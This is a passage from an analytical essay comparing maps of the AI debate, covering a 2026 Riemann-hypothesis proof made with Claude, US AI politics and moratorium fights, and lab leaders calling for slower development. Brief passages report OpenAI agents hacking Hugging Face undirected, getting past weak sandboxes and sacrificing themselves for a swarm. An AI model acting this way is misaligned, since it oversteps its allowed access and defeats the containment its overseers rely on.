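The definition concerns harm, but the blogger's reply to doomers also depends on doubts about methods. Early in 2026, a group of the best coding agents tried to write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, and "did a horrible job". People have studied compilers for decades, so if AI couldn't write one, the blogger saw no reason to believe it could improve the code behind its own intelligence.

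### What the Riemann proof changed

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library verified the proof. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

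Some doubts from 2023 look much weaker after this result. Critics often called language models "stochastic parrots", after the 2021 paper, meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. That description failed as a forecast of what such systems could achieve. Scott Aaronson titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), then had to add an update because some readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models. The blogger's inference from the compiler also failed, because one bad program early in the year was a poor guide to what models could do by November.

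Other doubts from 2023 still stand. Melanie Mitchell thought language models lacked the experience of acting in the world, but a proof about prime numbers doesn't require it. LeCun already grants that these models handle symbols well, so he can accept the proof without changing his view of how they compare with toddlers. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede), by two philosophers, argues that a real proof must give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. The same objection could apply to a far more capable machine, so it concerns what counts as mathematics rather than what AI can do.

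Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of language models after LeCun, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the models for months, and the work relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines that people had built over years. Few other fields have anything comparable. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an astonishing feat that didn't carry over to much else. He had been less definite in October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI or a trick that works only where a computer can check the answers.

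Marcus's point about human guidance may not last, because the next model may need less of it. His point about checking is stronger, and he had predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky agrees with him about what the proof depended on. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. They disagree about how much of the world can be tested the way mathematics can, and above all about whether AI research can.

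Kapoor and colleagues are testing this by having AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. The researchers see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that it can't. But some AI research produces a number that anyone can check, such as how fast a model trains, so the rejections don't settle the question. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

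The proof has little to do with diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor said before any such breakthrough. This protects their forecast from bad arguments, but only slower evidence can now test it, such as how many hospitals reorganize their work around AI. They also made two predictions that progress could refute directly. They doubted that AI would do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

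People can also still doubt AI's value. Marcus noted that the news barely moved Anthropic's share price after hours, and he still thinks AI isn't profitable enough to justify the money spent on it. The share price is weak evidence, since investors may already have expected such results. A theorem also doesn't help someone the police arrested because of faulty facial recognition, so internetofbugs's skeptics can keep their priorities whatever happens in mathematics.

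People doubt existential risk for different reasons, and their doubts hold up differently. Those who felt safe because AI was weak have lost some of that reassurance. LeCun thinks engineers can keep AI under control, and events outside mathematics bear on that more directly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. He may be right about the cause, but a leading lab still failed to prevent the incident, which is awkward for anyone who thinks controlling AI will be easy.

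## Can the same maps show politics?

The camps of 2023 don't map well onto left and right, because each American party contains people who fear AI, people who want it built faster, and people who think it is oversold. On the right, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, told Blaze Media that AI is "the central issue of our time". David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI czar, wanted companies to build AI with as few rules as possible. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House under Sacks, said the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. That would make him both an accelerationist and a capability skeptic.

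On the left, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centers, Compact reports. The building trades unions want the construction jobs and resist the idea, according to Gage's *The AI Factions*, a field guide to six political factions. The AI Now Institute (2025), a critic of the technology industry, argued that people who talk about AGI rarely make clear what it is or when it will arrive, and asked who benefits from the talk.

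Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favored heavier regulation than Republicans, but that members of the same party disagreed widely. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, sees AI as a new divide that cuts across the usual chart of party conflict, which has one axis from redistribution to free markets and another from social liberalism to social conservatism.

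Some of these differences are easy to miss because the groups use the same words. In Gage's glossary, AI safety researchers use "safety" to mean preventing extinction, ethicists mean preventing discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters mean protecting children. Technology investors on the right think the word is a cover for regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to keep out smaller ones. A senator who promises "AI safety" could mean any of the first three.

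### From a mailing list to the White House

Michel Justen based *A guide to the AI tribes* on a talk for new AI journalists. Justen works at a journalism center that AI safety's largest funder supports. The guide defines a tribe as people who see AI as more than a new product or the subject of their job, share basic beliefs about it, feel camaraderie, and have events, funders or online forums in common.

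The history starts around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would free humanity from its biological limits. Its members included Bostrom, the teenage Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky, now the leading doomer, began as something close to an accelerationist. Around 1998, he wanted to reach the singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, as fast as possible, and called this "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him.

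Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. But four years later the foundation made AI risk an official focus, and it has since given the cause more than $530 million.

These two wings of AI safety still quarrel, especially over Anthropic. Seven senior OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. Many people close to Yudkowsky consider Anthropic hypocritical for advancing a technology it calls dangerous. Many people close to Open Philanthropy think a cautious company has to be at the frontier to study the most advanced systems, set standards that rivals feel pressure to adopt, and warn governments in time. The AI safety tribe is therefore split on whether Anthropic should train its next model.

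Justen traces the ethicists to research on fairness in the mid-2010s, including findings in 2016 of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing. The ethicists have since merged into a wider left-leaning coalition, which Justen calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network. Its members also object to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work, and to its effect on critical thinking. The AI Now Institute has encouraged such a merger, urging researchers to make AI matter more to movements "fighting for economic populism and against tech oligarchy". The typical safety advocate, by contrast, likes technology and "loves a good Waymo ride" in a driverless taxi. Justen thinks Bluesky AI despises AI products even more than safety advocates do, although safety advocates think such products might someday end the world.

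Effective accelerationism has fewer adherents than at its peak in 2024. As Silicon Valley moved toward Trump, what Justen calls the Tech Right, whose leading figures are Andreessen and Sacks, took up its hostility to regulation. The MAGA base, represented by Bannon and the Georgia politician Marjorie Taylor Greene, distrusts Silicon Valley companies and worries about jobs, children and religion.

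The religious objection differs from the doomers' argument even where both lead to the same demand. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, describing the attempt to create something greater than the human mind as one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". A reliable alignment method would remove Yudkowsky's main reason for stopping, but it would not answer Allen's objection, which is to creating such a thing at all, even if it is obedient.

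Schneier and Sanders put people who worry about China in their own camp, the warriors. Justen doesn't count them as a separate tribe, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people draw opposite conclusions about what policies that requires. Safety advocates argue that regulation would help by making people trust AI enough to use it, while the Tech Right wants to leave companies alone. Safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want to keep advanced chips out of China. The Tech Right would rather sell the chips so that other countries come to depend on American technology.

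Contradictory policies alone can't disqualify a group, though, because the AI safety tribe is just as divided over Anthropic. Academics fail Justen's test more clearly because they lack a common ideology. They have also lost influence to companies, which hire 71 percent of new AI PhDs, while universities hire 20 percent. In 2011 the split was roughly equal.

### Bluesky and Truth Social

Two researchers compared how people discuss AI on Bluesky and on Truth Social, Trump's network, using them as stand-ins for left and right. Each network has about 2 million daily users, many of whom left Twitter for political reasons. The researchers collected about 500,000 Bluesky posts and 70,000 Truth Social posts containing AI keywords, then removed those that weren't about AI as a technology.

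They had GPT-5 extract about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per network. They then grouped claims with similar meanings and kept 30 topics that users of both networks discussed often, which left 3,460 posts. GPT-5 found 107 points of agreement and 102 of disagreement in these posts. The near tie means little, because some points repeat others and GPT-5 sometimes took a sarcastic post literally. Keeping only shared topics also removed any subject that one side cares about and the other ignores.

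The researchers wrote that 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were "very negative" about AI, against 15 percent on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that their chart seemed to show 64 percent of Bluesky claims as somewhat negative and only 15 percent as very negative. If the reader was right, Bluesky had more negative claims overall, but a smaller share of its claims were very negative than on Truth Social.

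One of the researchers agreed that this was worth pointing out, and conceded that the work was exploratory, had taken little effort and wasn't rigorous enough for firm conclusions. The Truth Social data was particularly poor. The researcher was much more confident that Bluesky lacked enthusiasm for AI, since even a manual search found hardly any posts there that clearly treated it as a force for good. The Bluesky finding fits Justen's description of Bluesky AI, but it can't show how the right feels.

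### Three camps on the right

The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, from August 2026, divides conservatives into skeptics, techno-optimists and a large group in between. The skeptics come mainly from the religious and populist right and include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the governors of Florida and Utah. They want to limit children's access to chatbots and restrict data centers. The techno-optimists, such as Sacks and Andreessen, are the smallest camp but have the most money and the most influence over the administration.

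These "skeptics" worry about mass unemployment because they expect AI to be good at people's jobs, so they are not skeptical of its capabilities. According to the article, few people still doubt what AI can do. A newcomer who saw the word both here and in internetofbugs's map would probably group together people who have little in common.

Most elected Republicans belong to the third camp, which favors business and growth but will make minor concessions to worried voters. Its members may ask data centers to pay extra for electricity but won't support a ban on building them. Justen's guide has no such group, because people without strong views about AI don't form a tribe. Leaving them out makes sense when describing communities, but it would be a serious gap in a guide to Congress, where people without strong views cast most of the votes.

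People within the same camp also disagree on some questions. Techno-optimists are split on whether the government should own shares in AI companies, and so are skeptics. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to China, while research institutes that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose it. City Journal interprets the quarrel between techno-optimists and populists as a continuation of an old one between the libertarian and traditionalist wings of American conservatism. If that's right, someone's opinion of Big Tech or free markets may predict their position better than their AGI forecast does.

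### The moratorium vote

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. Sacks supported it, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Most opponents noticed the ban only after the House passed the bill. Greene said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban.

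The ban's opponents had different reasons. Bannon didn't want "tech bros" to escape regulation for a decade. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, told Woolf that the ban would undo a law Texas had just passed to protect children. Seventeen Republican governors defended the powers of their states, and some senators feared losing popular internet grants, as Axios (2025) reported. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, on the left of the Senate, opposed the ban too.

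Republicans had enough senators to pass the bill without Democrats, but Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson opposed the ban. Ted Cruz, its main advocate, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, another Republican critic, on a five-year ban that exempted rules on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how the deal collapsed within about a day. The legal group LawAI found that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended, advocacy groups circulated the analysis, and Bannon called her office. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined an amendment to remove the ban.

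The amendment passed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. The margin greatly exaggerates the agreement among senators, because Cruz endorsed the amendment himself after seeing that he would lose.

Transformer considered the vote a victory for opponents of big technology companies more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium as long as it exempted laws protecting children and artists. Transformer's writer thought a moratorium covering only state laws against extreme risks would probably have passed.

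### Which maps would have predicted it?

Of the 2023 maps, Long's comes closest to showing the politics. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes doomers and realists joining forces against boosters who play down AI's risks. The safety groups that campaigned against the ban fit the doomer camp. Bannon, who fears that tech companies will impose "technofeudalism", fits the realist camp, as do Sanders and Warren if concentrated corporate power was their main concern. But Long's map couldn't have identified which Republicans would rebel, and Michael Lind, whom Long classed as a realist, later came out against new regulation.

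The coalition also had an unusually easy task, because it only had to stop a ban and its members didn't need to agree on any law. Long expected that doomers and realists would split over the European Union's AI Act, and the same could happen if Hawley and Sanders had to write a bill with Yudkowsky.

The Washington Post's guide would have put safety researchers and ethicists on the same side but had nobody like Hawley, since all its camps came from the AI world. A chart that runs from "AI is bad" to "AI is good" would have done worse. Paxton praised Texas's innovation and light regulation, and the governors endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. They could land well toward the "good" end and still oppose the ban. They objected to the federal government taking a decision away from the states, and none of the 2023 maps has an axis for that.

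Justen calls the alliance a "horseshoe coalition" because it joined the far left to the far right. The ends of Thierer's 2024 horseshoe are instead extreme opinions about AI. Justen's groups explain the vote well, since the MAGA base and Bluesky AI both opposed the Tech Right, but the guide came out after the vote, so it didn't predict the result.

### What happened next

Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they wanted to put the language into the annual defense bill, but the horseshoe coalition stayed together and kept it out. The coalition had little power inside the White House, though, and in December Trump went around Congress with an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

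In June 2026, a different alliance formed when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about advanced AI. Justen's tribes don't account for this alliance. The American Conservative's middle group covers the Republican half, and Gage includes a cross-party faction of "Pragmatists" who concentrate on the text of bills.

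By August the main fight had moved to data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York's centrist Democratic governor had ordered a one-year pause on them, and that a progressive state senator had pressed her to go further. Conservative activists with ties to the Tea Party were also protesting against data centers, although Trump was promoting them.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, the Tech Right's main network, which Andreessen helped to fund, spent on three competitive general-election races and lost them all, according to Gage's post-election edition of *The AI Factions* (2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the two industries' combined money in competitive races had backed losers. The rival Public First network, to which Anthropic gave $40 million, called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's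 campaign against regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

But Public First had backed candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by the Tech Right won and a Republican backed by Public First lost. Party seems to have mattered far more than AI faction in these races. The same goes for the groups Gage calls AI Populists, who care more about who has power over AI than about what AI can do. All 11 of their targets lost (one senator is counted twice), but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

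Contests without rival parties are better tests. In a Democratic primary in New York, groups favoring AI safety spent $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety law, and an industry group spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost, 39 percent to 35. Michael Bloomberg had put about $10 million into supporting the winner for reasons apparently unrelated to AI, so even this result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the factions.

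The horseshoe fit best in local ballot measures on data centers, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases across ten states. Opposition crosses party lines, with about three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans opposed to having a data center nearby. These votes don't show where anyone belongs on a map of AI opinion, because a person who uses chatbots every day may vote against a data center to avoid a higher electricity bill.

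### Open or closed?

Besides its alignment axis, the *AI SAFETY COMPASS* quiz has a policy axis that runs from "Closed Source", which the quiz defines as restricted access to AI, to "Open Source", or "democratized access". Both parties and most of the camps are divided on this issue.

A company that opens a model lets anyone download, run and change it. The company can't take the model back if criminals remove the safeguards or a rival country adapts it, so a doomer and a China hawk may both want to keep powerful models closed. Andreessen's allies want them open because they think restrictions protect large companies from start-ups. An ethicist may also want them open, so that outside researchers can examine them and a few companies don't control the technology.

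The word "democratized" makes the open end of the axis look more united than it is. Gage notes that Andreessen's firm uses "democratize AI" to mean open source with less regulation, while Mozilla and the AI Populists mean public ownership and access. Public ownership and open release are separate policies, since a government could own a model and keep it closed, or own no models and let companies release anything they like. The axis also has no position for Yudkowsky, who doesn't want anyone to build the most powerful models.

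## Whom do the maps misplace?

Mapmakers usually treat Yudkowsky as the standard doomer, but they disagree about where to place many other well-known people. A placement is wrong only if the person has said something that the camp's definition rules out. Disagreement between maps doesn't show this, since two authors may give the same view different names.

The table follows eleven people across the main maps. A dash means that the author doesn't place the person.

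| Person | ITPro Today (Washington Post) | Long | Schneier on Security | Other maps | Do the person's own statements conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | AGI believer | – | warrior | replacement (Amadori and colleagues) | no, but "warrior" and "replacement" leave out his fear of losing control |
| Dario Amodei | – | – | – | hype (Morris); replacement (Amadori and colleagues) | no, but both leave out his warnings |
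| Yoshua Bengio | – | doomer | doomsayer | AI safety (*A guide to the AI tribes*) | no, but the first two leave out his worry about power |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethicist | realist | reformer | ethics and bias (*A guide to the AI tribes*) | no |
| Geoffrey Hinton | – | – | doomsayer | AI safety (*A guide to the AI tribes*); doom (Morris) | no |
| Reid Hoffman | – | booster | warrior | bloomer (*Superagency*) | no |
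| Yann LeCun | – | booster | – | dismisser (*Three camps*); replacement (Amadori and colleagues) | partly, for "booster" |
| Gary Marcus | – | realist | – | – | no |
| Melanie Mitchell | – | realist | – | – | no |
| Elon Musk | no single camp | – | doomsayer | – | no, but the label leaves out that he builds AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | doomer | doomer | – | doomer (*Three camps*); AI safety (*A guide to the AI tribes*) | not today, but they would have in 1998 |

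Outright errors are rare. It is much more common for a label to be accurate but leave out half of what the person thinks.

Hoffman fits three labels: bloomer, warrior and booster. At Wharton in January 2025, he described bloomers as people who want to understand AI's risks and navigate them intelligently on the way to a better future. In the same talk, Knowledge at Wharton reports, he compared AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China, with Europe trying to play the referee. "The referee never wins," he said. Schneier and Sanders identify warriors by this kind of talk about national competition. He had also launched a company that day to speed up the development of cancer drugs, and Long's boosters worry most about missing out on such benefits.

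LeCun is the clearest misfit. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he also opposed slowing AI development. These views fit the booster camp, but he still has the doubts about current AI that made him an awkward booster in 2023. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that robots will need a completely new kind of system. Long defined the camp by several beliefs at once, so anyone who holds only some of them is partly misplaced.

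Readers who combine maps can also make the simpler mistake of confusing two people named Mitchell. Long's realist is Melanie Mitchell, who argued at the Munk Debate that AI was too limited to threaten humanity's existence. *A guide to the AI tribes* includes Margaret Mitchell, an ethicist who worked with Gebru on "model cards", which document what an AI model is for and how well it performs.

### Leaders who warn and build

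In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment then put the chance of human extinction at more than one in ten (Shontell, 2026, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, soon agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Later that month Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate, warning that AI could outpace people's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

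They asked for a slower pace, and none proposed to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) shows how badly the usual camps fit such people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, which makes him sound like a booster. He fears losing control of AI systems, as doomers do, and expects serious economic disruption, as gloomers do. He worries about leaving the technology to authoritarian powers, as warriors do.

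The three questions drawn from Long's framework don't help much either. Amodei and Yudkowsky both think that AI poses serious risks, that existential risk is a priority now, and that extremely capable AI is near. They disagree about whether developers can manage the existential danger while continuing to build. Yudkowsky thinks they can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely" and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

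This question splits the two positions in Long's framework that treat existential risk as a priority, so the six coherent positions become eight. One of Long's readers suggested much the same axis in 2023, and thought it was the main difference between Altman and Yudkowsky. Long wondered in reply whether there were two kinds of booster, those who think extinction is unlikely and those, like Altman, who think it is a real problem that companies will solve. The booster label would have fit Altman poorly by 2026, because Long's boosters worry most about too much caution and Altman was asking for more of it.

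### Can building AI make it safer?

Amodei defends building AI by arguing that the size of the risk depends on what people do. He rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that Anthropic can develop safety methods that other companies adopt, and can show candidates and customers that careful practices are possible. When a new employee joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

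He concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without Anthropic the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent. If Anthropic's example made the industry more careful and cut that chance by 8 percentage points, founding the company would have been right, even though it would be helping to build something with a 12 percent chance of ending in disaster. But if its presence also sped everyone up and added 10 points, the chance would be 22 percent, and the company should not have been founded.

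Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so nobody can measure either effect directly. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy. Yudkowsky, who thinks no one knows how to make a superintelligence safe, has little reason to lower the 20 percent figure. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

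Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that a 10 percent risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. He said he would pause or stop development if he had to, whatever OpenAI's investors thought. The article gives Musk's p(doom) as 10 to 20 percent and Amodei's as 10 to 25. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Altman's, because a p(doom) often has no deadline, but two of his competitors put the danger at or above the level he calls unacceptable. By his own rule, he can keep building only if he thinks the risk by the end of the decade is below 10 percent.

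Such promises are hard to judge until the people who made them have to give something up. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an institution you think is going wrong (exit) and trying to change it from inside (voice). Coxon left, while the people who run the companies have to decide whether to slow down. Umoh points out that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic alone. Anthropic did commit on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that OpenAI had said in August it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

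Critics disagree about the leaders' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, said Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Marcus thinks predictions of doom attract investors. LeCun told Forlini that such predictions are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also considers Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. If LeCun is right about the marketing, the warnings hurt the leaders' companies and are therefore more likely to be sincere. But Amodei's motives wouldn't show whether the danger is real or whether he can build AI safely.

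### Two worries and two kinds of power

Calling Bengio a doomer is correct but incomplete. Forlini reports that LeCun is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks, which means Bengio is. But Bengio also worries about who will control AI, as Long's realists do, and a map that puts each person in one camp has to leave out one of these worries.

This makes it harder to predict what Bengio would support. Someone who feared only extinction might accept a plan to let one government or a few trusted companies control all advanced AI, but Bengio would clearly object. One of Long's readers wrote that much alignment research aims to make AI controllable, so doomers may in effect be building a superweapon for the powerful people whom realists fear. Another reader replied that alignment researchers mean to align AI with human values collected from the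 general public, and wouldn't hand it to a president or a small clique. Bengio's second worry is about what happens if that plan fails.

*A guide to the AI tribes* places Bengio better than the 2023 maps do, because its description of AI safety includes concern about concentrated power. It says that after ChatGPT the movement came to worry about job loss and the power of AI companies as well as extinction. This broader description fits more of the camp's members, but it gives readers less information about what each one believes.

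Long's realists have the opposite problem. They supposedly share a worry about power, but Gebru worries about technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about China. A bill in Congress to subsidize American AI companies so that they could stay ahead of China would give people who mainly fear China a reason to vote yes and people who mainly fear those companies a reason to vote no.

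Long's grouping may also mislead people about doomers. A reader objected strongly to putting US-China rivalry in the same camp as Gebru's concerns, because anyone who fears extinction also needs to understand that rivalry. A race with China could leave developers less time for safety work. Amodei's September plan ends with global coordination that includes authoritarian governments, so he can't leave China to another camp.

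Marcus's own account of the risks still makes him a realist, but he is less hostile to alarmed insiders than the label may suggest. In September 2026 he defended Coxon against what he called attempts to assassinate Coxon's character. He thought some of Coxon's claims were true and others speculative, and valued the glimpse of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. But he didn't believe the forecast that humans might be gone within five years.

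### People who change their minds

A correct placement can also go out of date. In 1998, Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about the singularity, which he later came to fear. *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him as saying that people were "screaming in pain" and that the planet would probably be "scorched to a cinder or converted into goo", problems he expected superhuman intelligence to solve. Over 25 years, he might hardly have moved on a chart of how powerful AI could become, but he would have gone from one end to the other on a chart of how fast people should build it.

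Amodei's position changed faster. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very difficult to impose any restraint on it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he proposed restraints. He explained that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because that year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He said studying them to learn about the dangers of advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

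Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer of 2026, and progress had become much faster. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group, and some had sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two would now be useful, because researchers could learn a lot from the models they had.

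Amodei may have followed the same rule throughout: slow down once the extra time would do more for safety. A chart of policies would show a sudden conversion, even though his values may not have changed. He hasn't come to support a pause, either. In November he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable."

Musk's position has changed less than Amodei's, though most maps make Musk look inconsistent. In 2023 he signed the pause letter while reportedly preparing to start his own lab. In 2026 he wrote "Dario is right" about slowing down, while SpaceX was spending more on AI and, Berkowitz notes, selling data center capacity to Anthropic. Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2023 that many doomsayers were developing AI at full speed. They took this as evidence that a pause was unrealistic, but didn't put these doomsayers in a separate camp.

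Support for slowing down also doesn't show which camp someone belongs to. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, supports it because slower development would make progress smoother and therefore faster in the end. Sorting people by policy would put Rao with Amodei, but sorting them by how fast they ultimately want AI to advance might put Rao with Andreessen.

### When a typical view is enough

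Mapmakers have a reasonable defense against all these examples. A pole describes a typical view, and it can still be useful when a few people stand between poles. The Washington Post's guide called its subgroups "fairly fluid". In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen warns that people within a tribe vary a great deal, and that knowing someone's tribe isn't enough to know exactly what they believe.

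The defense works well for Hinton. He has said that development shouldn't stop, which separates him from Yudkowsky, but a newcomer who hears that he is a doomer will correctly expect him to warn about extinction. It also works for Gebru, who appears in a similar position on every map that includes her. And it would be unfair to fault a guide published in 2023 for omitting what Amodei wrote three years later.

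It works less well for Long's realists, because their typical view is unclear. Whichever of Gebru and Kitchen is typical, the other is misplaced. Calling either of them a borderline case doesn't help a reader learn what realists fear.

The defense fails for the laboratory leaders because they share a distinct position, which belongs on the map as its own pole, rather than falling between the other poles for unrelated personal reasons. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement in 2023 while running companies that were building the technology, and all three supported a slower pace in 2026 without giving up building it.

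A map meant to show how many people hold each view loses little by leaving out the handful who run leading AI companies. But Schneier and Sanders wanted to explain who would gain power, and Long wanted to help newcomers and policymakers follow the debate. For either purpose, the few people who decide when to train the next model matter more than the thousands who only have opinions about it. One of Long's readers thought the general public would find these leaders' position, that AI is very risky and that people should build it fast, the most confusing. A newcomer who knows only doomers and boosters may conclude that Amodei is lying about either the danger or his reasons for building AI.

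The Post's guide did better than most because it described AGI believers as people who cared about safety and were trying to build AGI anyway. It placed Altman close to where his recent statements would put him. He told Shontell that AI would eventually help to cure all diseases and that the world had reached a point of "great potential and real risk".

Leaving out the leaders also hides a disagreement about who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public, and he concludes that people should stop trusting Amodei with so much power. Karpf and Amodei could estimate the danger equally and still disagree about whether Anthropic should help decide how fast AI is developed.

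Whether a view is typical also depends on how many people hold it. The mapmakers of 2023 chose examples who were already famous, and Schneier and Sanders acknowledged that they had not counted the reformers. If most people in the debate combine views from several camps, as Bengio and Amodei do, these borderline cases would be typical.

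## Do the camps appear when people's views are measured?

Surveys could show whether people like Bengio and Amodei are exceptions. If the camps are real groups, knowing one of a person's answers should be enough to guess the rest, and few people should fall between the groups.

Researchers usually test the first condition with correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no straight-line relationship between the answers to two questions. A modest correlation doesn't predict an individual's answers well. If the answers to both questions follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.25, someone above the median on one question has a 58 percent chance of being above it on the other, not much better than a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 86 percent.

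Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that there are separate groups. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but most adults are somewhere in the middle, not in a tall, heavy camp or a short, light one. Separate groups can also produce a moderate correlation. Suppose a third of people held exactly the views of Long's doomers, a third those of his realists and a third those of his boosters. Answers to any two of the three questions drawn from Long's framework would then have a correlation of only 0.5 or −0.5. To find camps, a researcher has to look at how each person's answers combine.

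### Two worldviews among AI experts

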